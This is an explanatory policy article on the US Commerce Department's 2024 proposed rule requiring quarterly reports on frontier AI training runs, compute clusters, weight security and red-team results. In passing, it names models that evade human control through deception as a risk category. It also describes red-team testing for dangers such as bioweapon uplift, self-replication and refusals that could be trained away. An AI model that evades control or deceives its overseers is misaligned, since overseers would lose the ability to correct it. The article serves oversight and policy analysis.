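# Quarterly Reporting on Advanced AI Development in the US Commerce Department's 2024 Proposed Rule

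## Why the Commerce Department wanted regular reports on AI training

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule requiring companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, or acquire the largest computing clusters for training them, to report every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, including questions about safety tests, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The rule never took effect. It rested on an executive order by President Joe Biden that President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version.

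BIS is best known for administering US export controls, but it also surveys the industries that supply the military, and the proposal came out of that work. The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have added one section to the regulations on those surveys.

### Training runs, clusters and red teams

The AI models at issue consist mostly of very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the numbers slightly. BIS defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes pre-training, when the model is trained on an enormous general body of text or other data, and fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it responds to users.

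Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that the computers perform. They measure hardware by its rate, in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. A January 2024 Wired report, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reproduces as *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, gave the government's reporting threshold for models as a rate, when it was a total. The rate matters for computing clusters, which are large groups of machines with networking fast enough to train one model together.

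The government based the reporting threshold on computing operations because a developer can estimate them before a training run starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the main feature of the design as the use of technical criteria to trigger reports, so that officials do not have to guess which models will be dangerous. The weakness is that the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out to Wired that a model can be dangerous without crossing any threshold of computing power.

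Red-team testing is a structured search for flaws or dangerous abilities in an AI system, usually by people who act as attackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gave two examples of what these testers look for: whether a model can assist in cyberattacks or make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

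Biden's order also defined the models that worried the government, which it called "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models, trained on broad data and with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from using the dangerous abilities.

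### What Biden ordered in section 4.2

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) prints under *EO 14110*, he gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to develop them. They were to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

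- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security that protects the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owns and holds the finished model's weights, and how they guard them (anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model);
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company did in response.

The other duty applied to any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report this, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. Biden set provisional size thresholds for both duties and left Commerce to revise them.

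Biden's order uses the phrase "on an ongoing basis" only in the clause on developers. The clause on clusters requires owners to report an acquisition, development or possession. Neither clause sets a reporting interval. BIS chose the quarterly schedule and decided to apply it to both developers and cluster owners.

BIS also slightly widened the topics that companies would report on. The order listed three for developers, but the proposal's summary of section 4.2 of the order added a fourth, "other information" bearing on safety, reliability or national security risks. BIS included this fourth topic in the draft rule, where it would have let officials ask about nearly anything related to a model's safety.

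The order required developers to report the results of their red-team tests. Biden wanted the reports to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency. Until NIST had written that guidance, developers were to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. A company that had run no tests on those subjects would have had no results to send, but BIS would have learned that it had run none.

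### Why a defense statute

A president normally needs a statute to compel private companies to hand over information. Congress had passed no legislation on advanced AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president act to keep American industry ready to supply the national defense.

Section 705 of the DPA authorizes the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information, require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as this "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the statute. This power covers information needed "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

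BIS also relied on the DPA's definition of "national defense", which covers energy production, homeland security, space and aid to the critical infrastructure of foreign nations as well as military production. It also cited Congress's statement in the DPA that the international competitiveness of US industry affects its ability to support the national defense. Together, these passages allowed BIS to treat the state of a mostly civilian industry as a defense matter. Critics such as the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, thought this stretched the DPA well beyond its purpose.

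The statute was also practical to use because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had regulations for compulsory surveys. A company must answer in full by the deadline, even if it has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a customer. If it refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can go to court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. BIS treats every answer as confidential and may release one only if the under secretary who runs the agency determines that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. BIS also planned to collect the AI reports under a paperwork approval it already held for industry surveys in general.

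BIS carries out these surveys at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, and usually asks about employment, suppliers, finances, production and research spending. It says the surveys are meant to benchmark industries and draw attention to shrinking manufacturing capacity. Asking a software company whether its product could help someone make a biological weapon is very different. To use section 705, BIS had to explain how the answers would help the defense industry.

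### The four reasons

BIS gave four reasons, and tied each to a kind of information.

BIS's first reason concerned the supply of dual-use foundation models. It wrote that manufacturers already use AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more maneuverable and accurate, and to clean up signals in satellites and radar, while cybersecurity firms use it to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these further, and other countries were working to integrate such models into their own defenses. BIS reasoned that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do it, to decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model.

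The evidence BIS offered here is thin. Its footnotes cite the web pages of companies selling the products, including Shield AI, Northrop Grumman and IBM, and its examples concern AI in general. BIS was making a forecast when it said that large general-purpose models "could" bring the same benefits to a radar or a missile launcher.

The argument about reliability is stronger. A model that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon or vehicle can injure or kill people, and the military cannot use it where the margin for error is small. BIS therefore wanted to know how developers train their models to respond to different inputs and how they test them for safety and reliability. It also argued that an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on, so the government needed to know how developers protected their models before it could judge which were fit for defense use.

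BIS's last reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use dual-use foundation models to develop weapons or carry out other attacks. It wanted developers' red-team results on the four subjects named in the order so that the government could prepare. BIS again based its statutory argument on the defense industry, saying the results would help the government decide whether to invest in that industry to counteract the dangers, or whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

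In the first three arguments, the government is a prospective customer checking whether a product will be available, dependable and hard to sabotage. Only the last is about the possible threat from the models themselves, but it was the one that stood out in public. When BIS announced the rule, Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the agency, described its surveys as a way to inform the government "about emerging risks in the most important U.S. industries", and the announcement dwelt on cyberattacks and weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since the statute gave BIS a reason to put the customer's case first, however much weight officials privately gave it.

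None of the four reasons involves stopping anyone from training AI, and the proposal contains no license requirement, approval step or power to halt a training run. The actions BIS mentioned were stimulating development, investing and ensuring safeguards. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a client memorandum from the law firm Skadden, Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024) thought the information could also inform future export controls on AI models, which at the time faced few restrictions compared with AI chips.

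BIS said it needed an "ongoing assessment" of the industry because the technology was advancing and policymakers needed current information. A single survey goes out of date as soon as a company starts its next large training run. Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, said the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments".

### The survey of January 2024

BIS had already run one survey by then. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory questionnaire to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo discussed it the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Wired reported that she said the department was using the DPA to make companies report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say what the government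 would do with the answers.

Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, "especially AI safety test results", and that owners of large computing clusters also had to report. It did not mention a survey. Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the White House had apparently meant a survey, but they could do so only after BIS published the proposal in September. Raimondo and the White House had described something like a continuing obligation, whereas BIS later disclosed a questionnaire, which its September announcement called a "pilot survey".

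Neither BIS nor the White House named the recipients in these statements. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers wrote that BIS had sent the survey to select companies and that major AI developers and providers of computing power had responded. In July 2024, Aaron Holmes (2024) filed a public-records request, *AI disclosures*, for whatever Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had submitted under section 4.2. His list is a reasonable outsider's guess at who was reporting.

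BIS said the survey collected the information that section 4.2 called for. In a statement the month after the proposal, the Department of Commerce said companies had told it about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. The statement does not indicate how detailed this information was, or whether officials learned anything from it that the companies had not already made public.

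Outside reactions in January were mostly favorable, at least among people worried about AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Wired that it seemed reasonable for the government to know what AI companies were doing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called the reporting an important step, but said much more was needed and hoped Congress would act.

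The proposed rule would have turned this exercise into a standing duty, and the largest change was that companies would have had to report without being asked. In an ordinary BIS survey, the agency picks the recipients, and a company it doesn't contact doesn't have to report anything. Under the proposal, a company would have had to work out for itself whether its training runs or clusters were large enough to report. BIS could then have heard from developers it didn't know existed, which matters in a field where a new company can raise enough money for a very large training run within a year or two.

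Companies would have had to disclose their plans as well as past activity, and to keep reporting each quarter while they were training or building at that scale. Those that had completed the January survey would have had to send BIS only additions, updates and changes to their earlier answers.

BIS announced the proposal on 9 September 2024 and published it in the Federal Register on 11 September. It gave the public until 11 October to comment, and said it was particularly interested in views on the quarterly schedule, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and the thresholds that would decide who had to report.

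## Which companies would have had to report

Companies would have had to measure themselves against two thresholds, one for training runs and one for computing clusters, and notify BIS if they crossed either or planned to within six months. In the draft regulation, printed in the Federal Register, BIS listed two activities that would have triggered a report:

- conducting any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred trillion trillion);
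- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A company could have crossed one threshold without crossing the other. If a developer rented its computers from a cloud provider, the developer would have reported the training run and the provider would have reported the cluster. BIS did not define "coming into possession", so it is unclear whether a developer that rented a whole cluster for a year would have had to report the cluster too.

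### The threshold for training runs

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Biden's order, and BIS added a note on how to count them. Training consists mostly of multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Many chips do this in a single instruction, so a developer could reasonably count each step as one operation or two. BIS counted it as two. A run with 6 × 10^25 of these steps would therefore have come to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceeded the threshold, though it would have been well under if each step counted once.

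The trigger covered "any AI model training run". BIS wrote in the proposed rule's introduction that it intended the duty for dual-use foundation models, but the trigger itself had no such limit. Read literally, it would have required a company training a very large video generator to notify BIS even if the model could do nothing dangerous. The trigger was broad, but it would have spared companies from deciding whether their own models were security risks before reporting them.

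For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. BIS left that threshold out of the draft regulation and said it would cover these models in a separate survey, without giving a date. So a company training a protein model with 10^24 operations would not have had to send a quarterly notification.

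### How many chips make a reportable cluster

BIS changed the definition of a cluster more than the definition of a run. The order (Federal Register, 2023) had included an interim definition for Commerce to use until it wrote its own.

| Condition | Interim definition in the order | BIS's proposed definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | All machines in a single datacenter | None |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
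| Theoretical maximum for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

The higher networking speed would have excluded clusters with slower connections, which are less suited to training one large model. But without the single-datacenter condition, the definition would also have included machines spread over several buildings or sites, provided fast links joined them. Both definitions require only that the machines be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines count as connected if a chain of links joins them. BIS did not explain either change or specify whether the 300 Gbit/s applies to a single link or to all of a machine's links combined.

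BIS specified "without sparsity" so that companies would use a chip's ordinary speed. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers advertise a higher speed for calculations where this is possible. Using that speed would inflate the numbers.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS published the proposal, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. Only the very largest training clusters of 2024 were about that size.

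The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to multiply. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 of them would reach the threshold. With 32-bit numbers, it performs less than 7 × 10^13 operations per second, and about 1.5 million would be needed. The words "for AI training" rule out some of this range, since developers seldom train large models entirely in 32-bit numbers. But developers do use both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so a company with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was above the threshold based on 8-bit speed or below it based on 16-bit speed.

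BIS had already dealt with this problem in its export controls on AI chips, where it multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers the chip processes. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. BIS could have used that formula in this rule.

Newer chips also reduce the number needed. The Nvidia generation that followed the H100 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and at that speed 40,000 chips are enough. Chip speed and precision matter less for the training-run threshold, because training a given model on given data takes the same number of multiplications at any precision.

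### Covered US persons

The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which BIS defined as US citizens and lawful permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. The term "company" was also broad and could include universities, research centers and other nonprofit groups.

The reporting requirement depended on who did the training, not where the computers were. An American company could not have avoided reporting by training its model in a datacenter abroad, but it might have avoided it by using a foreign subsidiary. A branch is part of the company itself, whereas a subsidiary is a separate legal entity. Lawyers at Steptoe (2024) noted that BIS mentioned only branches, which suggested to them that the rule didn't cover subsidiaries. That would be a sizable gap for multinational technology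 companies. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because US citizens count as covered persons wherever they are. An American engineer conducting a training run for a subsidiary in Dublin might have had to report it personally, though it seems unlikely that BIS intended this.

The rule mostly did not cover foreign companies unless they trained models through a US entity. In the order, Biden separately directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train very large models.

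It is unclear who would report for an open-source project when contributors work informally and nobody clearly owns the model. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, raised this problem in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). She argued that a duty to report ownership and security measures could discourage people from taking part. This is a fair point about open-source software in general, but few informal groups can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and the open models near that threshold come from large companies, so it is clear who trained them.

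### Zero to 15 companies

When it published the proposal, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It needed the estimate to certify that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. The range is surprisingly wide for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers in January, and BIS did not explain how it reached that range. The estimate also omits companies that would have had to report because they planned to cross the thresholds within six months.

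BIS added that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing *Tracking large-scale AI models* by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computing power developers use. Epoch AI also projected there that the top models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, and that governments might need to raise their thresholds to keep up. BIS expected the number of reporting companies to grow, but said that updating the thresholds might limit the increase.

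The projection was only slightly early. Grok-3 is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed 10^26. Elon Musk's xAI released it in February 2025, five months after BIS published the proposal.

### When several stages make one run

Since BIS's definition of a training run covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training, every stage counts as training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgments of its answers. BIS did not say whether the computation used in each stage should be added together.

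The interim test in the order covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which points to the total behind the finished model. BIS's version covered a "training run" using more than that. Lawyers at Mayer Brown described the proposal as keeping the order's threshold for models, but only the number is the same. Under BIS's wording, a developer that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have to report if the two counted as one run, which would total 1.2 × 10^26, but not if they counted as separate runs.

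BIS's wording does have the advantage of excluding small fine-tuning runs on someone else's model. If a small company took a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with a tiny fraction of that, it would arguably have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations under the order's wording. Under BIS's wording, it would have conducted only a small run and would not need to report. BIS could have kept this advantage and closed the gap by telling developers to add up all the stages they carried out themselves on the same model.

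In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, complained about the "lack of clarity" in the definition and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that would not count. It also wanted a consistent way of measuring computing power, and suggested drawing on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up.

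Researchers who count models have to make the same choice, and BIS could have copied Epoch AI's approach. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. It also excludes the experiments that developers run before the final training run, though these experiments can use a great deal of computing power. BIS did not address them. Because a model learns from data in each one, a single experiment above 10^26 operations would have counted, but a thousand smaller ones probably would not have.

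### Which models have crossed 10^26

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. In a list reflecting its assessments as of mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It gave only two of them an estimate above 10^26:

- Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels a high-precision estimate;
- Claude Opus 4, from the company Anthropic, at 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. Its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 includes the threshold.

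OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below the threshold at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, but this was a low-precision estimate. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI often infers the computing power from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose true figures it knew, this method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 above 10^26. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate.

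More recent figures are less certain. In a July 2026 listing, Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. For models whose developers disclose little, contributors to online forums have made their own estimates. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, may have used 10 to 25 times as much computing power as the original GPT-4, or about 2 to 5 × 10^26 if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. It also supposes that their developers followed pre-training with reinforcement learning on a similar scale, which could double the total if the stages are added together. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at probably 1.3 × 10^27, 13 times the threshold, and considers the same possible for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are informed guesses from people with no access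 to the companies' records, and quarterly notifications would have given BIS much better information.

Training runs have not grown with every release. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI concentrated on expanding post-training, the stages after pre-training, instead of building a bigger model. Epoch counted only the final training run, and thought the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments were included. If the mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, then GPT-5, the more important product, was also below 10^26, and its training would not have triggered a notification.

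Even so, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company can develop several models, so the number of companies reporting would have grown more slowly.

### Is computing power the right trigger?

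Omaar mainly objected to using computing power at all, calling it "a poor measure of AI model risk". Like Samuel Hammond, she thought a smaller model might be dangerous, and she added that a model that took enormous computing power might be harmless. She wanted BIS to base the threshold on how well models perform and to revise it as capabilities changed. She also pointed out that the AI Safety Institute at NIST, another part of the Commerce Department, had recommended judging risk by a model's capabilities in its July 2024 draft guidelines.

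Later events give her some support. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. BIS might have received a notification about the larger model but not about the one that was better at coding. Biden's order also implicitly reflected part of the point, since its threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower.

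The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored the rule, defended computing power more modestly, as an "interim and evolving threshold", in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). That seems about right, mostly because BIS wanted to hear about training runs up to six months ahead, when a developer can estimate the number of operations but has no model to test. Omaar did not say which tests or scores should trigger a report, or how a performance threshold could apply to a planned run. Such a threshold could supplement the computing threshold by catching, after training, capable models that used fewer than 10^26 operations.

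The proxy also mattered less than the objection implies, because BIS could have asked a company that crossed a threshold about more than the run or cluster that triggered reporting. Its questions were to cover "any developed dual-use foundation model". If OpenAI had reported a large cluster, BIS could have asked about GPT-5 regardless of how it was trained. Only developers with neither a very large run nor a very large cluster would have escaped reporting.

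Keeping the threshold up to date would have been difficult. As more companies crossed 10^26 operations, BIS would have been under pressure to raise it to keep the number of reports manageable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so BIS would have had to lower the threshold to track a fixed level of danger. BIS promised to update the thresholds as technology advanced, but did not say which of these aims it would follow.

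## What companies would have told the government, and when

A company above either threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would first have emailed BIS. The draft regulation, printed in the Federal Register, set four filing dates a year, each about two weeks after a quarter ended.

| Filing date | Quarter just ended | Include activities planned up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 April | January to March | 15 October |
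| 15 July | April to June | 15 January |
| 15 October | July to September | 15 April |
| 15 January | October to December | 15 July |

Consecutive six-month windows would have overlapped by three months, so a developer that planned far enough ahead would have mentioned the same training run in two emails before starting it.

A developer that decided in March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September would have had to notify BIS by email by 15 April. BIS would then have sent the company questions, which it would have had to answer within 30 calendar days of receiving them. BIS set no deadline for sending the questions, so the due date for the answers would have depended on when it sent them. If the email or the answers were incomplete, BIS would have told the company, which would have had 14 calendar days to file again, and another 14 each time the new version was still incomplete.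 BIS could also have asked the company to clarify its answers within seven calendar days. The company's next email would have been due by 15 July, and BIS would then have sent a new set of questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned extensions only for the seven-day replies. But the new section would have been added to the existing survey regulations, which let BIS extend other deadlines too, generally by no more than two weeks, if a company is making reasonable progress. Asking for an extension doesn't suspend the deadline under those regulations.

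A company that had finished its large projects would still have had to send BIS an "affirmation of no applicable activities" on the filing date for each of the next seven quarters. If a developer had sent one notification on 15 April 2025 and never trained another large model, its last affirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027. Another large training run in the meantime would have restarted the count. Companies that had never sent a notification would not have had to send affirmations.

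The reporting system suited training runs better than clusters. Biden's order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. BIS's trigger was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, all of which are events rather than continued possession. Under a literal reading, a company could have reported a new cluster, begun sending affirmations the next quarter, and stopped reporting in less than two years while the cluster was still running.

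### Planned runs, or past ones as well?

BIS gave two different accounts of what the email should cover. In the introduction to the proposal (the preamble), it wrote that companies would report activities that "occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the six months after it. In the draft regulation, paragraph (a)(2)(i) of the new section 702.7 would have required companies to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification". That paragraph did not mention past activities, and neither did BIS's example, in which a company filing on 15 April should include everything planned until 15 October.

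The preceding paragraph of the proposed rule would have imposed the duty to report on anyone who "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" an applicable activity. A developer in the last month of a large run, with nothing else planned, would therefore have had to send an email, but under the instructions for its contents, the developer would have had nothing to list.

Law firms told their clients different things about what companies would have to report. Arnold & Porter, in an article on Mondaq, and Steptoe wrote that a company would have to report activities from the past quarter and plans for the next six months. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) describes only planned activities as reportable. So does the short summary in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*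 (2024), where the notification covers "plans for the subsequent six months". Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) quotes the "engages in, or plans" sentence without choosing between the two readings. None of these notes mentions that the two passages differ.

BIS probably meant to cover both past activities and plans. It said so in the preamble, and the words "engages in" would have little purpose otherwise. But a preamble only helps to interpret a regulation, and a company that reported only its plans could have cited the rule's text in its defense. The difference matters most for a training run that a company decides on and finishes between two filing dates, because a list of plans would never include it. BIS could have fixed this in the final rule by adding a few words on past activities to paragraph (a)(2)(i).

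The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had welcomed the January 2024 survey, read the proposal as covering the past quarter and thought even that was too little. In its comment to BIS, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the institute asked that each company's first notification summarize all its relevant activity to date and its current safety and security measures. Later notifications would describe changes. This makes sense for a company new to the system, since BIS would otherwise learn about its next model before the one already on the market. BIS already had a baseline for companies that had answered the survey.

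### What BIS would have asked

Companies would have told BIS very little in the email. Steptoe's lawyers thought it could be "fairly general", with no standard format. BIS did not require it to include the number of operations, the starting date, the model's purpose or the datacenter's name. Companies would have given the details only in their answers to BIS's questions. These answers had to cover four topics: training plans and the security of the training process, custody of the model weights, red-team results, and the catch-all BIS had added on safety, reliability and national security risks.

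BIS would have had to ask about all four topics and could have asked about others. Companies would have learned what form their answers should take only after sending a notification. Dorsey (2024), a law firm, told clients that the questionnaires might be short and uniform, or detailed and tailored to each company. It expected BIS to have a strong incentive to ask more and more, because officials wanted to judge whether models were fit for military use. It also warned companies that let foreign customers use their clusters to expect questions about those customers, and suggested they might need contracts giving them access to the necessary data.

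The only number BIS published suggests that the reports would have been moderately detailed. It estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all reporting companies. If 15 companies reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or around 80 a quarter. That is enough time to write a careful account but not to hand over and explain large amounts of test data.

None of the four topics covers computing clusters. Biden's order required owners to report a cluster's location and total computing power, and BIS repeated this in the preamble but left both items out of the regulation. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own would have had to answer questions about red-team tests and weights, but the regulation didn't require BIS to ask where its clusters were, though BIS presumably would have asked anyway.

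Keeping most of the detail out of the regulation would have let BIS rewrite its questionnaire each quarter as testing methods changed, without publishing a proposal and taking comments, as amending a regulation normally requires. However, companies could not have prepared their answers in advance, and BIS would have learned nothing of substance until its staff had written to them. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, asked BIS to describe the required information more clearly in the final version.

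The DPA would have limited what officials could ask, even under the very broad fourth topic. Section 705 requires regulations ensuring that, before starting an inquiry, the government defines its scope and purpose and confirms that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS's survey regulations repeat both conditions. If another federal office had already tested a model thoroughly, the company might have argued that BIS should get the results from that office.

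### The four dangers BIS left out of the regulation

In the preamble, BIS asked for red-team results on the four dangers named in Biden's order: biological weapons, software exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The regulation's paragraph on red-team results refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing" and names none of the four.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) proposed adding the four missing dangers to the regulation, along with a reference to the testing guidance that NIST had published in draft. METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and has evaluated models with OpenAI and Anthropic. BIS could have asked about the four dangers without this change, but if they had been in the regulation, later officials would have had to keep asking, and companies would have known which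 results to keep.

METR also caught a mistake in the wording. BIS asked companies to describe steps taken "to improve performance on these red-team tests", a phrase it took from Biden's order. A high score on many of these tests means the model is good at something dangerous, such as helping to plan a biological attack, so improving performance would make the model more dangerous. METR suggested "improve safety" instead.

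The regulation's definition of a dual-use foundation model also lists dangers, but the list differs from the one in the preamble. It includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and models that evade human control through deception, but not self-replication. A company trying to work out which tests were "relevant" would have had two different lists to consult.

Whichever list applied, BIS would have collected results only from tests that companies had chosen to run. METR's proposed wording was likewise limited to tests "that the company has conducted". This would have given companies a reason to test less, since a developer that tested thoroughly would have had more bad results to report than one that barely tested. Confidentiality would have weakened that incentive, and so might the expectation that answering "none" every quarter would attract officials'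 attention. Steptoe's lawyers thought companies might review their own procedures in response to BIS's questions, because the answers could influence later policy.

METR listed results that BIS could request. For biology, it suggested scores on two sets of test questions, how often testers could get harmful information out of the model, and "uplift" studies, which compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without the model's help. For cyberattacks, it included results on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It also proposed asking companies how much their employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year, and which measures the companies had adopted from the research organization RAND's five-level scale for securing model weights.

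METR wanted companies to report how long participants in the uplift studies had, how experienced they were, what software supported the model, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. These details can matter more than the score. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will give study participants little help, but it might give much more to someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away.

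METR meant the tests for BIS's questionnaire, not the regulation, and expected newer ones to replace them. One of them was SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

### Raw data, outliers and the testers' credentials

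The Future of Life Institute asked BIS to require much more detail, including anonymized profiles of the red-teamers, any anomalous results and all the raw data. It also listed categories that every report should cover, such as the testing method, the scenarios, the errors found and any data the company had excluded.

The case for tester profiles is the easiest to accept. If testers find nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or they may not have known what to look for. The institute wanted each tester's field, years of experience, earlier red-teaming work, certifications, type of employer and possible conflicts of interest. A company could compile this once and update it, and it would help officials decide how much weight to give a reassuring result. The testers would be hard to anonymize fully, because few people have worked for decades on biological weapons and also test AI models,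 but the profiles would have had the same legal protection as the rest of the answers.

The argument for reporting outliers is also strong. Chaudhry gives the example of 100 biology experts who get an average "uplift" of 10% from a model, meaning the model makes them 10% better at procuring and developing a biological weapon than they would be using other methods. Ten of those experts could have got 20% and another ten nothing. When one success could be catastrophic, the top ten matter more than the average. They may have found a way of using the model that others could copy.

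The best performers may also have been lucky. If each expert attempts only a few tasks, some will do much better than others by chance, even if the model helps everyone equally. To tell skill from luck, officials would need to know how many tasks each person attempted and whether the best performers did well again on new ones. Outlier results are therefore most useful when reported with the methodological details METR wanted.

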